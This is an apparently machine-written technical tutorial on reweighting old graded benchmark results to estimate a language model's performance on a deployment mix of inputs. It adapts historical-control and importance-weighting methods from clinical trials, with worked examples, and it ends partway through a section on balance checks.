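# Reweighting old benchmark results to estimate deployment performance, and resizing an evaluation when its inputs shift

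## The problem, and the clinical-trial method it borrows

Evaluators usually run an AI model on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, grade each answer, and report the share that are right. Whoever deploys the model wants to know the share of right answers on the inputs that real users send, and this can be quite different even if the model has not changed. Reweighting estimates deployment performance from the old results, without grading anything new. Medical statisticians use the same technique to reuse patient data from earlier studies, and some pair it with a rule for enlarging a study partway through if the new patients differ from the old ones.

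Suppose an evaluator holds 1,000 graded results for one model. Of the inputs, 700 were short coding questions, and the model got 90% of them right. The other 300 were questions about long documents, and there it managed 60%. The overall score is 81%. A company then puts the model to work, and its logs show the opposite mix: 30% coding questions and 70% document questions. If the model is still right 90% of the time on the coding questions and 60% of the time on the documents, the company should expect

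0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 60% = 69%.

This weighted average is the reweighted score. Each old document result now counts slightly more than twice as much as it did originally, and each old coding result counts slightly less than half as much.

Task type is a covariate here, meaning a feature of an input that the evaluator knows before seeing the outcome. Language and length are also covariates, as are age and sex when the study is of patients. The outcome is what the study measures afterwards, such as a grade or a patient's score on a memory test. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs that a model receives in real use over a stated period, since the mix can change from month to month. Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the chance of success on any given kind of input stays the same. The company can confirm from its logs that the mix changed, but not that the 60%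 success rate still holds for documents, because the logs contain no grades. If the company's users send dense contracts and the old test set held news articles, the 69% estimate is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

There is little reason to expect a benchmark's mix of prompts to match that of any deployment. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that averaging over a benchmark's prompts treats them as a random sample from some real-world distribution of interest. They hold that this assumption is generally false, and that the relevant distribution depends on the use case. The choice of mix can also change which model looks best. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines four benchmarks into one score, with 70% of the weight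 on two sets of mathematics problems, 20% on science questions and 10% on questions about common misconceptions. These weights are illustrative, not drawn from real traffic, and the preferred combination of model and prompting strategy depended on them.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a theoretical reason to think that the plain average will often overstate a model's performance. He uses the example of a bridge with a safe 2-metre span and a dangerous 8-metre span. An engineer who averages the two spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. In his model, users likewise land more often in the large gaps in an AI system's knowledge. This result depends on a benchmark that counts each gap once, whatever its size. Real test sets can overstate or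 understate performance. For example, if coding questions had made up more than 70% of the company's logs, the reweighted score would have been above 81%.

### Why trials reuse old patients

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to a control, which is a placebo or an existing treatment, and compare the outcomes. The number of patients they need depends partly on the variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their average. Higher variance makes a difference between the groups harder to detect, so the trial needs more patients. When a model's answers are graded right or wrong, the variance is largest if the model succeeds about half the time.

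The size of the trial then depends on two rates, the type I error rate and power. The type I error rate is how often a test shows a difference when there is none. Power is how often it detects a real difference of a stated size. The draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), gives the conventional settings as a type I error rate of 2.5% in the direction that favours the drug and power of 80% or 90%. *Sample size re-estimation in blinded hybrid-control design using inverse probability weighting* (Kojima, Orihara and colleagues, 2025) gives an Alzheimer's example. The trial needs 220 patients per group to detect a difference of 3.5 points on a scale of cognitive impairment, with outcomes that typically lie about 13 points from their average.

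Recruiting enough patients for a trial can be slow or impossible. Zhu, Izem and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Controlled Trials*, list the usual obstacles: rare diseases, ethical objections to giving a placebo to people who are deteriorating quickly, cost, and long follow-up. But the control treatment has often been tested in an earlier trial, and patients from that trial can serve as a comparison for the new treatment, in which case they are called historical controls. According to *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, the statistician Stuart Pocock popularised combining them with newly randomized patients. Researchers mostly borrow control patients rather than treated ones, because the experimental treatment tends to change from one trial to the next.

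A hybrid-control trial still assigns new patients at random, but adds historical controls to the control group. This lets researchers assign more of the new patients to the new treatment. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* explains that if the historical controls look too different from the new controls, researchers can use the new controls alone.

Valancius, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A causal inference framework for leveraging external controls in hybrid trials*, show how much precision a trial can gain by borrowing control patients from another. They reanalysed part of SUNFISH, a trial of the drug risdiplam for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare muscle-wasting disease. The trial's investigators had randomized 180 patients, two to the drug for every one to placebo. Valancius and colleagues kept the 159 with complete data who met their criteria,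 and added 48 placebo patients from an earlier trial of another drug. Depending on the method, the confidence intervals were 80% to 93% as wide as the interval from the trial alone. Interval width shrinks with the square root of sample size, so enlarging the whole trial by 16% to 56% would have had roughly the same effect. The estimated benefit fell from 2.33 points on a motor-function scale to between 1.79 and 1.93, but all the analyses still found a benefit.

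The old patients need weights because they are rarely the same mix of people as the new ones. If patients over 80 made up 40% of the old control group but make up only 20% of the new trial, each of them should count half as much as before, and each younger patient a third more. With several covariates, there are soon too few patients to cover every combination. Kojima and colleagues instead use inverse probability weighting. They estimate, from each patient's covariates, the probability of belonging to the new study rather than the old one, and compute the weights from that probability. *Transporting*, a methods guide, describes the result as a "pseudopopulation" with the same covariates as the target population.

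Weighting corrects for a change in who the patients are, but not for a change in how similar patients fare. Their outcomes could shift, for instance, if the standard of care changes between trials, a concern that *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* rightly raises. Zhu and colleagues call a difference in outcomes that remains after accounting for the covariates "outcome drift".

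The Alzheimer's data suggest this is a practical worry. Kojima and colleagues take their patients from two trials by the same research group. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes that group's trials as ideal candidates for borrowing, with the same design, control treatment and entry criteria, and comparable patients. Yet the old placebo group averaged 29.0 on the impairment scale and the new one averaged 33.4. This 4.4-point gap is larger than the 3.5-point effect that Kojima and colleagues set out to detect. They recorded four covariates (age, sex, education and a baseline test of mental state), which account for between 1.3 and 2.2 points of the gap, according to a rough calculation from their published regression coefficients. The rest is due to chance or to something the four covariates don't capture.

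### From patients to prompts

Most of the parts of a hybrid-control trial have a counterpart in an AI evaluation.

| Clinical trial | AI evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Patient | Prompt, or other input |
| Age, sex, baseline severity | Task type, language, length |
| New treatment | New model |
| Control arm | Incumbent model |
| Clinical outcome | Grade |
| Historical control | Old graded result of the incumbent |
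| Enrolment | Sampling of prompts from deployment |
| Change in the standard of care | Change in the model version, the tools it can use or the grading rubric |

The correspondence between trials and evaluations is loose in a couple of places. Patients are scarce, but a busy deployment produces more prompts in an hour than anyone could use. Evaluations are short of grades instead. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, note that reliable grades may require experts, careful rubrics or repeated adjudication. A method that reduces the number of patients in a trial is therefore usually useful to an evaluator as a way to reduce the number of grades.

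The other difference matters more: an evaluator can give the same prompt to two models and compare the answers directly, while a patient in an ordinary two-group trial receives either the treatment or the control. Zhang and colleagues point out that estimating the gap this way can be more efficient than scoring each model separately and subtracting, since a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. An evaluator who can still run the incumbent and afford to grade its answers therefore needs historical controls less than a doctor does. The case for borrowing is strongest when the provider has withdrawn the old model or when grading is expensive.

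### Two uses of old results

Old results can serve two purposes, which are easy to confuse because the weighting step is nearly the same in both.

The company in the opening example has one model, that model's old grades and a log of ungraded deployment inputs. It wants a single-model estimate, such as 69%. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes the medical version, in which a health system has a model that predicts patients' risk, outcomes for patients in one population, and only covariates for the population where it plans to use the model. Weighting the errors from the first population gives an estimate of the error in the second. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* uses a similar calculation. The researchers knew the right answer for only some hospital admissions,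 so they weighted those to represent all the admissions their model would face.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, apply the idea to language models that write code. They reweight a model's results on existing benchmarks to predict its score on a new set of prompts, without running any code the model would write for them. Their premise is that once the model and the scoring method are fixed, the mix of prompts determines the expected score. This is true of the full prompts, but the weights come from a numerical summary of each prompt, so they cannot correct for anything the summary leaves out.

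Now suppose the company is considering replacing its model. It runs the new model on fresh deployment inputs and grades the answers. It could use the incumbent's old results as the control, weighted so that their inputs resemble the fresh ones, ideally alongside some fresh results from the incumbent. This borrowed-control comparison applies the hybrid-control trial design to AI. Valancius and colleagues distinguish borrowing controls, which is meant to make a comparison more precise, from transporting a result, which is meant to make it apply to another population. Zhu and colleagues leave transporting out of their main review because it requires different assumptions and methods, and they discuss those methods only in a supplement.

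An error in the old results also affects the two uses differently. If the old grader was stricter than the new one and the incumbent's old results are 4 points too low, a single-model estimate will also be 4 points too low, which may or may not matter to the company. In a borrowed-control comparison, a new model that is exactly as good as the incumbent will look 4 points better. Collecting more results makes this worse, because the chance of declaring the false difference significant approaches certainty as both sets of results grow. Even in good conditions, as *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* notes, nobody can strictly control the type I error rate while also using outside data to gain power. If the comparison includes fresh results from the incumbent, the evaluator can check the old results against them, whereas a single-model estimate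 has no deployment grades to check against.

A reweighted score is right only if the test set covers the kinds of input found in deployment and success rates on those kinds of input carry over from the test set to deployment. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, describe the second assumption as untestable when there are no outcomes from the target population.

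The other question is whether blinded resizing works when the evaluator has recorded only some of the features that shifted. Blinded resizing means changing the planned sample size by a rule fixed in advance, without seeing the results under comparison. One of the two rules that Kojima and colleagues propose uses only covariates. When the old and new patients differ, the weights become uneven, the old patients provide less information than planned, and the rule increases the number of new patients. But an unrecorded feature has no direct effect on the weights, so the rule may not increase the sample size, and a larger sample would not remove the bias. Shoji, Yokota and Herrmann (2026), in *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data*, found a related problem in simulations of a different hybrid design, which groups patients by a few recorded features and borrows old controls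 within each group. When they weighted the old controls, the type I error rate rose above its intended level if covariates beyond those few features were present.

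## Deciding whether old results can be reused

Before computing any weights, an evaluator has to decide exactly what number they want, and then check whether the old records can supply it.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) defines the quantity for prediction models in general as the average error that one fixed model would make over the population where someone plans to use it, under one fixed rule for scoring errors. For a language model, "the model" has to include everything that affects its answers: the version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the sampling settings, the tools it can call, and the scaffold (the software that feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs).

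The company in the earlier example might therefore write down that it wants to estimate the share of answers that are correct under its current rubric, for one dated version of the model with document search switched on, across all requests from paying customers between April and June. It should also decide whether to weight requests or customers equally, because one customer with an automated script can send more requests than all the others combined.

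Trial statisticians make the same choice explicitly. Hanada and Kojima (2026), in *Outcome-blinded sample size re-estimation*, study trials in which every new patient gets the new treatment and past patients are the only control group. Their target population is the patients who actually enrol, so they weight the past patients to resemble the new ones. Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials*, recommend settling the question and the analysis plan before choosing a historical control. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* adds that researchers should list the variables they need and their rules for including patients before they search the old data. Evaluators need this precaution too, because someone who already knows that one old test set gives 69% and another gives 78% can usually find a reason to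 prefer one of them.

### Pocock's criteria for old data

In 1976 Pocock proposed six conditions that historical controls should meet, and *Summarising salient information on historical controls* reproduces them in full. Each translates fairly naturally into a check on evaluation records.

| Pocock's criterion | Check on the evaluation records |
| --- | --- |
| A precisely defined standard treatment, identical to that of the new controls | Same model version, system prompt, scaffold, tools and sampling settings |
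| A recent study with the same eligibility rules | A comparable date, and the same rules for which prompts to include |
| The same methods of evaluating treatment | Same grader, rubric and scoring rule, including the number of attempts per prompt |
| A comparable distribution of important patient characteristics | A similar mix of task types, languages and lengths |
| The same organisation and largely the same investigators | Same team and evaluation software |
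| No other reason to expect different results | No leakage of test items into training, and no other known change |

Weighting can help only with the fourth criterion. For example, if the old evaluation gave the model five attempts at each prompt and counted the best one, no choice of weights will turn its result into a score for single attempts.

Leakage is a less visible problem. If test items were in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers, and its old score will overstate how well it handles new inputs of the same kind. In a borrowed-control comparison, leaked items can inflate the incumbent's score and make a better replacement look worse. The evaluator should be suspicious of any item that was public before the model's training data ended.

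A change of grader is easier to correct for if someone kept the old answers. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from the evaluation of Crysvita, a drug for an inherited bone disease. The main outcome was a radiologist's score for the severity of rickets, which depends partly on judgment. One radiologist therefore scored the X-rays of both the treated children and the historical controls, without knowing which were which. Severity fell by 50% to 59% in the treated children and by 12% in the controls. An evaluator can likewise mix old and new answers, remove the labels that distinguish them, and give them all to one grader.

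Old data rarely meet Pocock's criteria exactly. Pocock intended the criteria for adding old controls to newly randomized ones, but Jahanshahi and colleagues report that FDA reviewers have also applied them when there were no new controls. The maker of the epilepsy drug Lamictal XR compared 223 treated patients with the control groups of eight earlier studies. The FDA examined the differences one at a time, including the medicines patients were already taking, the regions they came from and the way each study calculated its main outcome. Its advisers then voted 14 to 0 to accept the comparison.

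*Summarising salient information on historical controls* replaces the pass-or-fail criteria with ten questions about the old and new studies. It suggests comparing even characteristics that don't predict the outcome, since a difference in them may hint at a difference in something nobody recorded. For example, an evaluator could compare the apps that requests came from, even if the app has no effect on accuracy. Ghadessi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under different assumptions about any criterion that the old data fail. They also prefer to start with good historical controls and design the new study to match them, which evaluators can easily do by keeping the old rubric and software for the new run.

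Reweighting cannot correct some differences between datasets. If one study required patients to stop their previous treatment for some time before joining, it includes only those who survived that period. An old test set has the same problem if someone deleted every prompt on which the model timed out.

### Exchangeability and overlap

Pocock's list is practical, but weighting mathematically requires only two conditions, exchangeability and overlap. Exchangeability means that inputs with the same recorded covariates have the same chance of success, whichever dataset they came from. This is the part of covariate shift that stays fixed, the success rate for each kind of input, with "kind" defined by the features the evaluator has. Overlap means that every kind of input seen in deployment also occurs in the old test set.

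Write *x* for a combination of recorded covariates, *p* for how common it is, and *m* for the model's success rate on it. The deployment score is

Σ *p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) × *m*<sub>new</sub>(*x*).

The evaluator has no deployment grades, so *m*<sub>new</sub> is unknown. Exchangeability allows *m*<sub>old</sub> to take its place. Multiplying and dividing by *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*), which is possible only if overlap holds, then gives

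Σ *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) × [*p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*)] × *m*<sub>old</sub>(*x*).

This is an average over the old results, with each one multiplied by the ratio in brackets. That ratio, called the importance weight, is how common an input is in deployment divided by how common it was in the old test set.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives an example in which exchangeability fails. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it, and then rate its summaries more favourably than other people would. Suppose such readers approve of 90% of a terse model's summaries and everyone else approves of 50%. If 80% of the old ratings came from readers who like concise prose, the old score is 82%. If a company then gives the model to all its staff, half of whom like concise prose, the score will be 70%. If the documents are the same in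 both periods, weighting by document type or length will not change the 82% estimate.

Overlap fails if 15% of deployment requests are in Portuguese and the old test set had none. The weight for Portuguese requests would be 15% divided by zero. If the reweighted score on the other requests is 80%, the overall score could be anywhere from 68% to 83%, depending on how the model does in Portuguese. The evaluator can report that range, or report 80% and say that this score covers only 85% of requests.

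Having very few old examples of a kind of input is almost as bad as having none. Ulichney and Coston require the ratio to stay below some fixed limit, which is stricter than requiring at least one old example. If only one of 1,000 old prompts were in Portuguese, that prompt would get a weight of 150 and determine 15% of the score.

Exchangeability and overlap are hard to satisfy together. Recording more features makes exchangeability more believable, but it also divides the inputs into smaller groups, some of which will have no old results. An evaluator who ignores language will find no gap in overlap, but the Portuguese problem remains as a failure of exchangeability. This is worse because the evaluator can find a gap in overlap by comparing the two sets of inputs, but can't test exchangeability without deployment grades.

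Old results need a further correction if graders looked at only some of the answers, because the graded ones may be a biased selection. Ulichney and Coston also divide each graded result by the probability that an input like it received a grade. This works if, among inputs with the same covariates, the choice of which to grade was unrelated to the outcome. For example, it won't work if graders mostly saw answers that users had complained about and nobody recorded the complaints.

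### Results from a different model

Reweighting one model's results can't estimate another model's performance. If the replacement in the opening example gets 85% on both coding questions and documents, its overall score is 85% whatever the mix. Reweighting the old model's results still gives 69%, which is a good estimate only for the old model. The same problem can arise when a provider updates a model without changing its public name.

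Some methods use earlier models' results to predict a new model's score, usually by running the new model on a small set of informative test items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that old scores can bias the estimate for a new model toward outdated patterns. If the error on models held out from the analysis is unstable, or worse than that of a random subset, the survey advises adding random tests of the new model or running the full benchmark.

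Off-policy evaluation instead weights the outputs. In reinforcement learning, where the name comes from, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions; here the policy is a model that chooses a response. Suppose people have graded the old model's answers. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give a particular answer to the same prompt, that answer's grade counts double. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* to estimate how often a new model's first response would be the one people prefer, given human rankings of another model's responses. Their synthetic tests allow seven possible responses to each query. They warn that the estimate can vary widely when the two models are not similar.

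With long text, the models are almost never close enough. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the weight is also a product. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes how small differences per token compound until a few samples dominate. This reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted results that would give about the same precision. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) found that, across 217,454 responses during a language model's training, the spread of the log weight grew roughly with the square root of the response's length.

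As a rough calculation, suppose the ratio of the two models' probabilities is typically 10% above or below 1 at each token, and that tokens are independent. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the average squared weight then multiplies from token to token. Here it grows by 1% per token, reaching 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. The effective sample size is roughly the number of graded answers divided by this average, so 10,000 graded answers of 1,000 tokens each would have an effective sample size of less than one.

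This is somewhat too pessimistic, since the average squared weight can exaggerate how many samples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that, under fairly general conditions, the number is about *e*<sup>*D*</sup>, where *D* is the average logarithm of the weight when the new model writes the answers. In this example *D* is about 0.005 per token, so an evaluator would need on the order of 150 graded answers for answers of 1,000 tokens, 22,000 for 2,000 tokens, and nearly 500 million for 4,000.

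The calculation also needs token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids them by comparing the meanings of old and new answers. It gives an old graded answer more weight if its embedding, a numerical summary of its content, is close to those of the new model's answers. It then uses these weights to correct grades that other language models assign to the new answers. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, OTROPE's estimate of GPT-4's win rate was off by 3 to 5 percentage points. The error was 41 points for ordinary importance weighting with weights estimated by a classifier. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, OTROPE's error was 7 to 10 points, which is too large for choosing between two similar models. OTROPE also needs fresh answers from the new model, so it reduces only the human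 grading.

### Rerunning the old model instead

An evaluator who can still run the old model can avoid much of this trouble by giving both models the same deployment prompts and having the same person grade both answers on the same day. Drug trials use patients from outside the trial as controls because they have to. Jahanshahi and colleagues found 45 drug approvals between 2000 and 2019 that were based on such controls, and 36 of them were for rare diseases, which have few patients to recruit.

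This is a serious objection to borrowing old results. Suppose, for example, that both models succeed on 65% of deployment prompts, only the new one succeeds on 9%, only the old one succeeds on 5%, and both fail on the rest. The new model's success rate is then 74%, and the old model's is 70%. With a budget of 1,000 grades, the evaluator could run both models on the same 500 prompts. The estimated gap would have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.7 percentage points.

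The evaluator could instead use all 1,000 grades on the new model and borrow old results for the incumbent. With an effective sample size of 1,000 old results, the standard error is 2.0 points, which is worse than pairing even if the old results have no bias. Borrowing matches pairing at an effective sample size of about 2,500. With unlimited old results the standard error is 1.4 points, so borrowing can improve on pairing by at most 0.3 points, and a slightly stricter old grader would cancel that gain.

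Rerunning a model produces new answers, but those answers still need grades. Jin and Syrgkanis treat answering and grading as separate steps, and prove that replayed answers plus a small experiment that randomly assigns models to users are enough to estimate each model's value. The biased ratings in ordinary logs can then only make the estimate more precise. Their proof covers single exchanges in which the evaluator has stored everything the model saw, but not longer conversations, where a user's second message depends on the first answer.

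Borrowing old results is still worthwhile in a few situations, such as when experts must do the grading and many good old results are available. In the example above, with an effective sample size of 10,000, grading 1,000 new answers is as precise as using about 1,300 grades on pairs. At $50 per grade, borrowing saves roughly $15,000.

If the provider has retired the old model, the evaluator may still be able to make a paired comparison by running the new model on the old prompts, provided someone kept them and they haven't leaked into the new model's training data. The evaluator can then weight each pair to match the deployment mix. If only the old scores and covariates survive, borrowing is the only option.

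Reusing old results also helps when a company can't share its users' prompts. Calculating simple weights requires only the share of requests in each category, such as short coding questions in German. The company can count the requests in each category itself and send the totals to an outside evaluator.

### A decision list

1. Write down the model version, settings, tools, users, period and grading rule. Discard old results that nobody can match to a model version and a grading rule.
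2. If the results come from a different model, use them only as that model's side of a comparison.
3. For a comparison, if both models still run and the budget covers two grades per prompt, run them on the same deployment prompts and skip the borrowing.
4. Have the current grader mark a sample of old answers without knowing which are old. If the new marks differ from the original ones, regrade all the old answers or drop them.
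5. Remove items that may have leaked into training.
6. List the features likely to affect success, and compare how common they are in the old and deployment inputs. Report what share of deployment the old results don't cover.
7. If an important feature is missing from either dataset, grade a fresh sample, or publish the reweighted score with bounds on how wrong it could be.

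## Computing the weights and the reweighted score

If an evaluator has sorted the old and deployment inputs into a few categories, computing each importance weight takes one division. If the inputs are described by many features, the evaluator has to estimate the weights with a statistical model.

Both calculations rely on the same identity. Write *y* for the grade of an answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and *w*(*x*) for the importance weight *p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*). Then

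average of *y* in deployment = average of *w*(*x*) × *y* in the old data.

Old inputs of one kind all have the same weight, so the average of *w* × *y* among them is that weight times their success rate. Averaging *w* × *y* over all the old inputs therefore gives the weighted sum from the previous section, which equals the deployment score if exchangeability and overlap hold. The evaluator needs only a grade and a weight for each old result, not a success rate for each kind of input.

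The identity also holds when any feature of the input replaces *y*. According to *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026), the true ratio is the only weight that satisfies it for all such features. Replacing *y* with 1 shows that the weights should average 1. Replacing *y* with a feature that is 1 for German prompts and 0 for all others shows that the weighted share of German prompts in the old set should equal their share in deployment. An evaluator can check both conditions without any deployment grades.

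### An example with three categories

Suppose an old test set has 1,000 graded results, and the deployment logs show a different mix.

| Category | Old results | Correct | Share of old set | Share of deployment | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short coding tasks | 600 | 540 (90%) | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Long coding tasks | 300 | 210 (70%) | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Non-English tasks | 100 | 40 (40%) | 10% | 30% | 3 |

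The raw score is 790 out of 1,000, or 79%. The reweighted score is

(0.5 × 540 + 1.33 × 210 + 3 × 40) / 1,000 = (270 + 280 + 120) / 1,000 = 67%.

The uneven weights reduce precision. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (600 × 0.25 + 300 × 1.78 + 100 × 9), or about 632. The 100 non-English results contribute 900 of the 1,583 in the denominator, so they cause most of the loss.

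Survey statisticians call this method post-stratification. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which documents Meta's software for correcting unrepresentative surveys, describes it and several alternatives. One alternative, raking, helps when a company will share its totals by language and by task type, but not for each combination of the two. Raking adjusts the weights to match the language totals, then the task-type totals, and repeats until both match. It doesn't guarantee the right share for a combination such as long tasks in German.

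*CORA* (2026) uses category weights to set a safety threshold for an AI agent that operates a phone. The categories are the apps on the screen, and each app's weight is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the calibration data, kept between a minimum and a maximum.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Counting fails once the features include length in words or an embedding, because few inputs have exactly the same values. The usual solution is to pool the old and deployment inputs and train a classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict which dataset each input came from. If the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of coming from deployment, the odds that it did are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

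These odds also depend on how many inputs the evaluator happened to collect from each source. The pool contains about *n*<sub>new</sub> × *p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) deployment inputs of kind *x* and *n*<sub>old</sub> × *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) old ones, where *n* is the size of each dataset. The odds are the ratio of the two, so

*w*(*x*) = odds × *n*<sub>old</sub> / *n*<sub>new</sub>.

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives the same correction. Suppose the evaluator in the example pools the 1,000 old inputs, of which 100 are non-English, with 5,000 logged requests, of which 1,500 are non-English. An accurate classifier gives each non-English input in the pool a 1,500 / 1,600 = 93.75% probability of coming from deployment, or odds of 15 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 1,000 / 5,000 gives a weight of 3, as before.

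An evaluator who forgets the correction will get weights that are all five times too large. This doesn't affect the score if they divide by the sum of the weights, because any constant factor cancels. Steingrimsson and colleagues rely on the same fact when they fit a model with weights from two samples collected separately. Inverting the ratio is a worse mistake, and an easy one to make, since some software reports the probability that an input is old. In the example, it would raise the score to 86% instead of lowering it to 67%.

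Fitting the classifier may not take much data. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for detecting when an AI agent is failing at its task, uses classifier odds to compare failed runs with successful ones. A few hundred examples and a simple logistic regression were enough to control its false alarm rate.

Another method is to estimate the two frequencies separately and divide one by the other. Shi and colleagues do this for coding benchmarks, fitting one neural network to the embeddings of the old prompts and another to those of the new ones. Classifiers are usually easier to fit when there are many features. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on embeddings of sound recordings. The separate estimates were unstable until the researchers compressed each embedding to eight numbers,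 while a logistic regression classifier worked on the embeddings directly.

### Choosing the features

The weights should account for features that have shifted and that affect the model's success. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature associated with a model's errors a "prediction error modifier". Which features qualify depends on the model and the scoring rule. For example, prompt length may strongly affect one model's success but barely affect another's. The evaluator can look for such features by comparing success rates in the old grades across languages, prompt lengths and so on.

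Including every available feature can make the estimate worse, because a feature that has shifted without affecting success makes the weights more uneven and removes no bias. Suppose the company's app adds a header to every deployment request, and only two of the old prompts have it. A classifier that uses the header will give those two prompts nearly all the weight. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *MANDOLINE*, simulated this problem with an irrelevant feature that was present in all the new data and rare in the old. When the feature was rare enough, the weighted estimate was worse than the uncorrected score.

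Chen and colleagues proposed using coarse categories, which they called slices. The evaluator writes simple yes-or-no rules, such as whether a sentence contains "not", and computes the weights from the answers alone. This limits how large the weights can get and ignores irrelevant differences in wording, but it misses any shift that the rules don't describe. In one test, a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With a single rule about shared words, their estimate of its accuracy was off by 16.9 percentage points. Adding rules for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. Slices are still in use, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes them as a way to avoid estimating weights over every feature.

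Text embeddings need no rules and can pick up differences that nobody thought to list. They also pick up formatting, spelling and other details that may have no effect on success. The individual numbers in an embedding rarely have a clear meaning, so an evaluator can't easily tell which differences the weights have corrected.

As a compromise, the evaluator can define a few features, such as task type, difficulty and whether the prompt needs outside knowledge, and have a language model label every old and deployment input. The closest evidence for this approach comes from keyword rules that Chen and colleagues wrote for online comments. One rule marked a comment as mentioning men if it contained "male", "man" or "men". The rules made some mistakes, but the accuracy estimates were about as good as those based on the dataset's own annotations.

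Labelling errors matter more when they differ between the two datasets. Suppose that, in the three-category example, the labeller mistakes a random 20% of the non-English tasks for long coding tasks. If this happens in both datasets, the reweighted score is 67.9%, which is 0.9 points too high. If it happens only in the deployment data, the error doubles to 1.8 points. The evaluator should therefore use the same labelling model and instructions for both datasets, and remove any formatting that shows which one an input came from. The labeller also shouldn't see the grades.

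### Why many features make the weights unstable

Many small shifts can together greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a yes-or-no feature applies to 50% of old inputs and 60% of deployment inputs. Inputs with the feature get a weight of 1.2, those without it get 0.8, and 1,000 old results have an effective sample size of 962. With ten independent features that have each shifted this much, the effective sample size is about 676. With 50 features it is 141, and with 100 it is 20. The same compounding makes it impractical to weight long answers token by token, and it happens even if the evaluator knows every weight exactly.

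The weights are estimates, and using many features makes them less accurate. If there are more features than inputs, a logistic regression can nearly always separate the two datasets perfectly, even when both are random samples from the same source. It then gives every old input a near-zero probability of coming from deployment, and the differences between those probabilities are mostly noise. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* warns about this kind of overconfidence. Evaluators can reduce it by penalizing large coefficients in the classifier, or by compressing the embeddings first.

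Weighting can be inaccurate even after compression. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) compressed embeddings of chatbot conversations to 15 numbers and combined them with the raters' characteristics to estimate the average helpfulness rating, from 1 to 100, that a different population would give. In a test with simulated ratings, weighting alone was off by 25 points on average, while the unweighted average of the old ratings was off by 1.3. The weights also had to correct for raters who dropped out, which made them harder to estimate. Part of the error may be due to the formula, which doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. Because all the ratings are positive, weights that average well below 1 would pull the estimate down.

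Guerdan and colleagues got better results by estimating the ratio directly. Without the correction for dropouts, their method chooses the function *w* that minimizes

average of *w*(*x*)² over the old inputs − 2 × average of *w*(*x*) over the deployment inputs.

For each kind of input, this is *p*<sub>old</sub> × *w*² − 2 × *p*<sub>new</sub> × *w*, which is smallest when *w* = *p*<sub>new</sub> / *p*<sub>old</sub>. The method never computes odds, which are very sensitive to small errors in the classifier's probability when that probability is close to 1.

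A simple test for instability is to split the old set in half at random and estimate weights from one half to the other. Since nothing has shifted, the weights should all be close to 1. For ratios estimated by classifiers, *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) recommends training several classifiers and checking whether they agree.

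### Checking balance, normalizing and clipping

The next step is to compare the weighted old set with deployment, one feature at a time. Sarig and colleagues divide each difference in averages by the feature's standard deviation in the target population, so features on different scales are comparable. In the three-category example, the gap for non-English tasks is 0.44 standard deviations before weighting and zero after.

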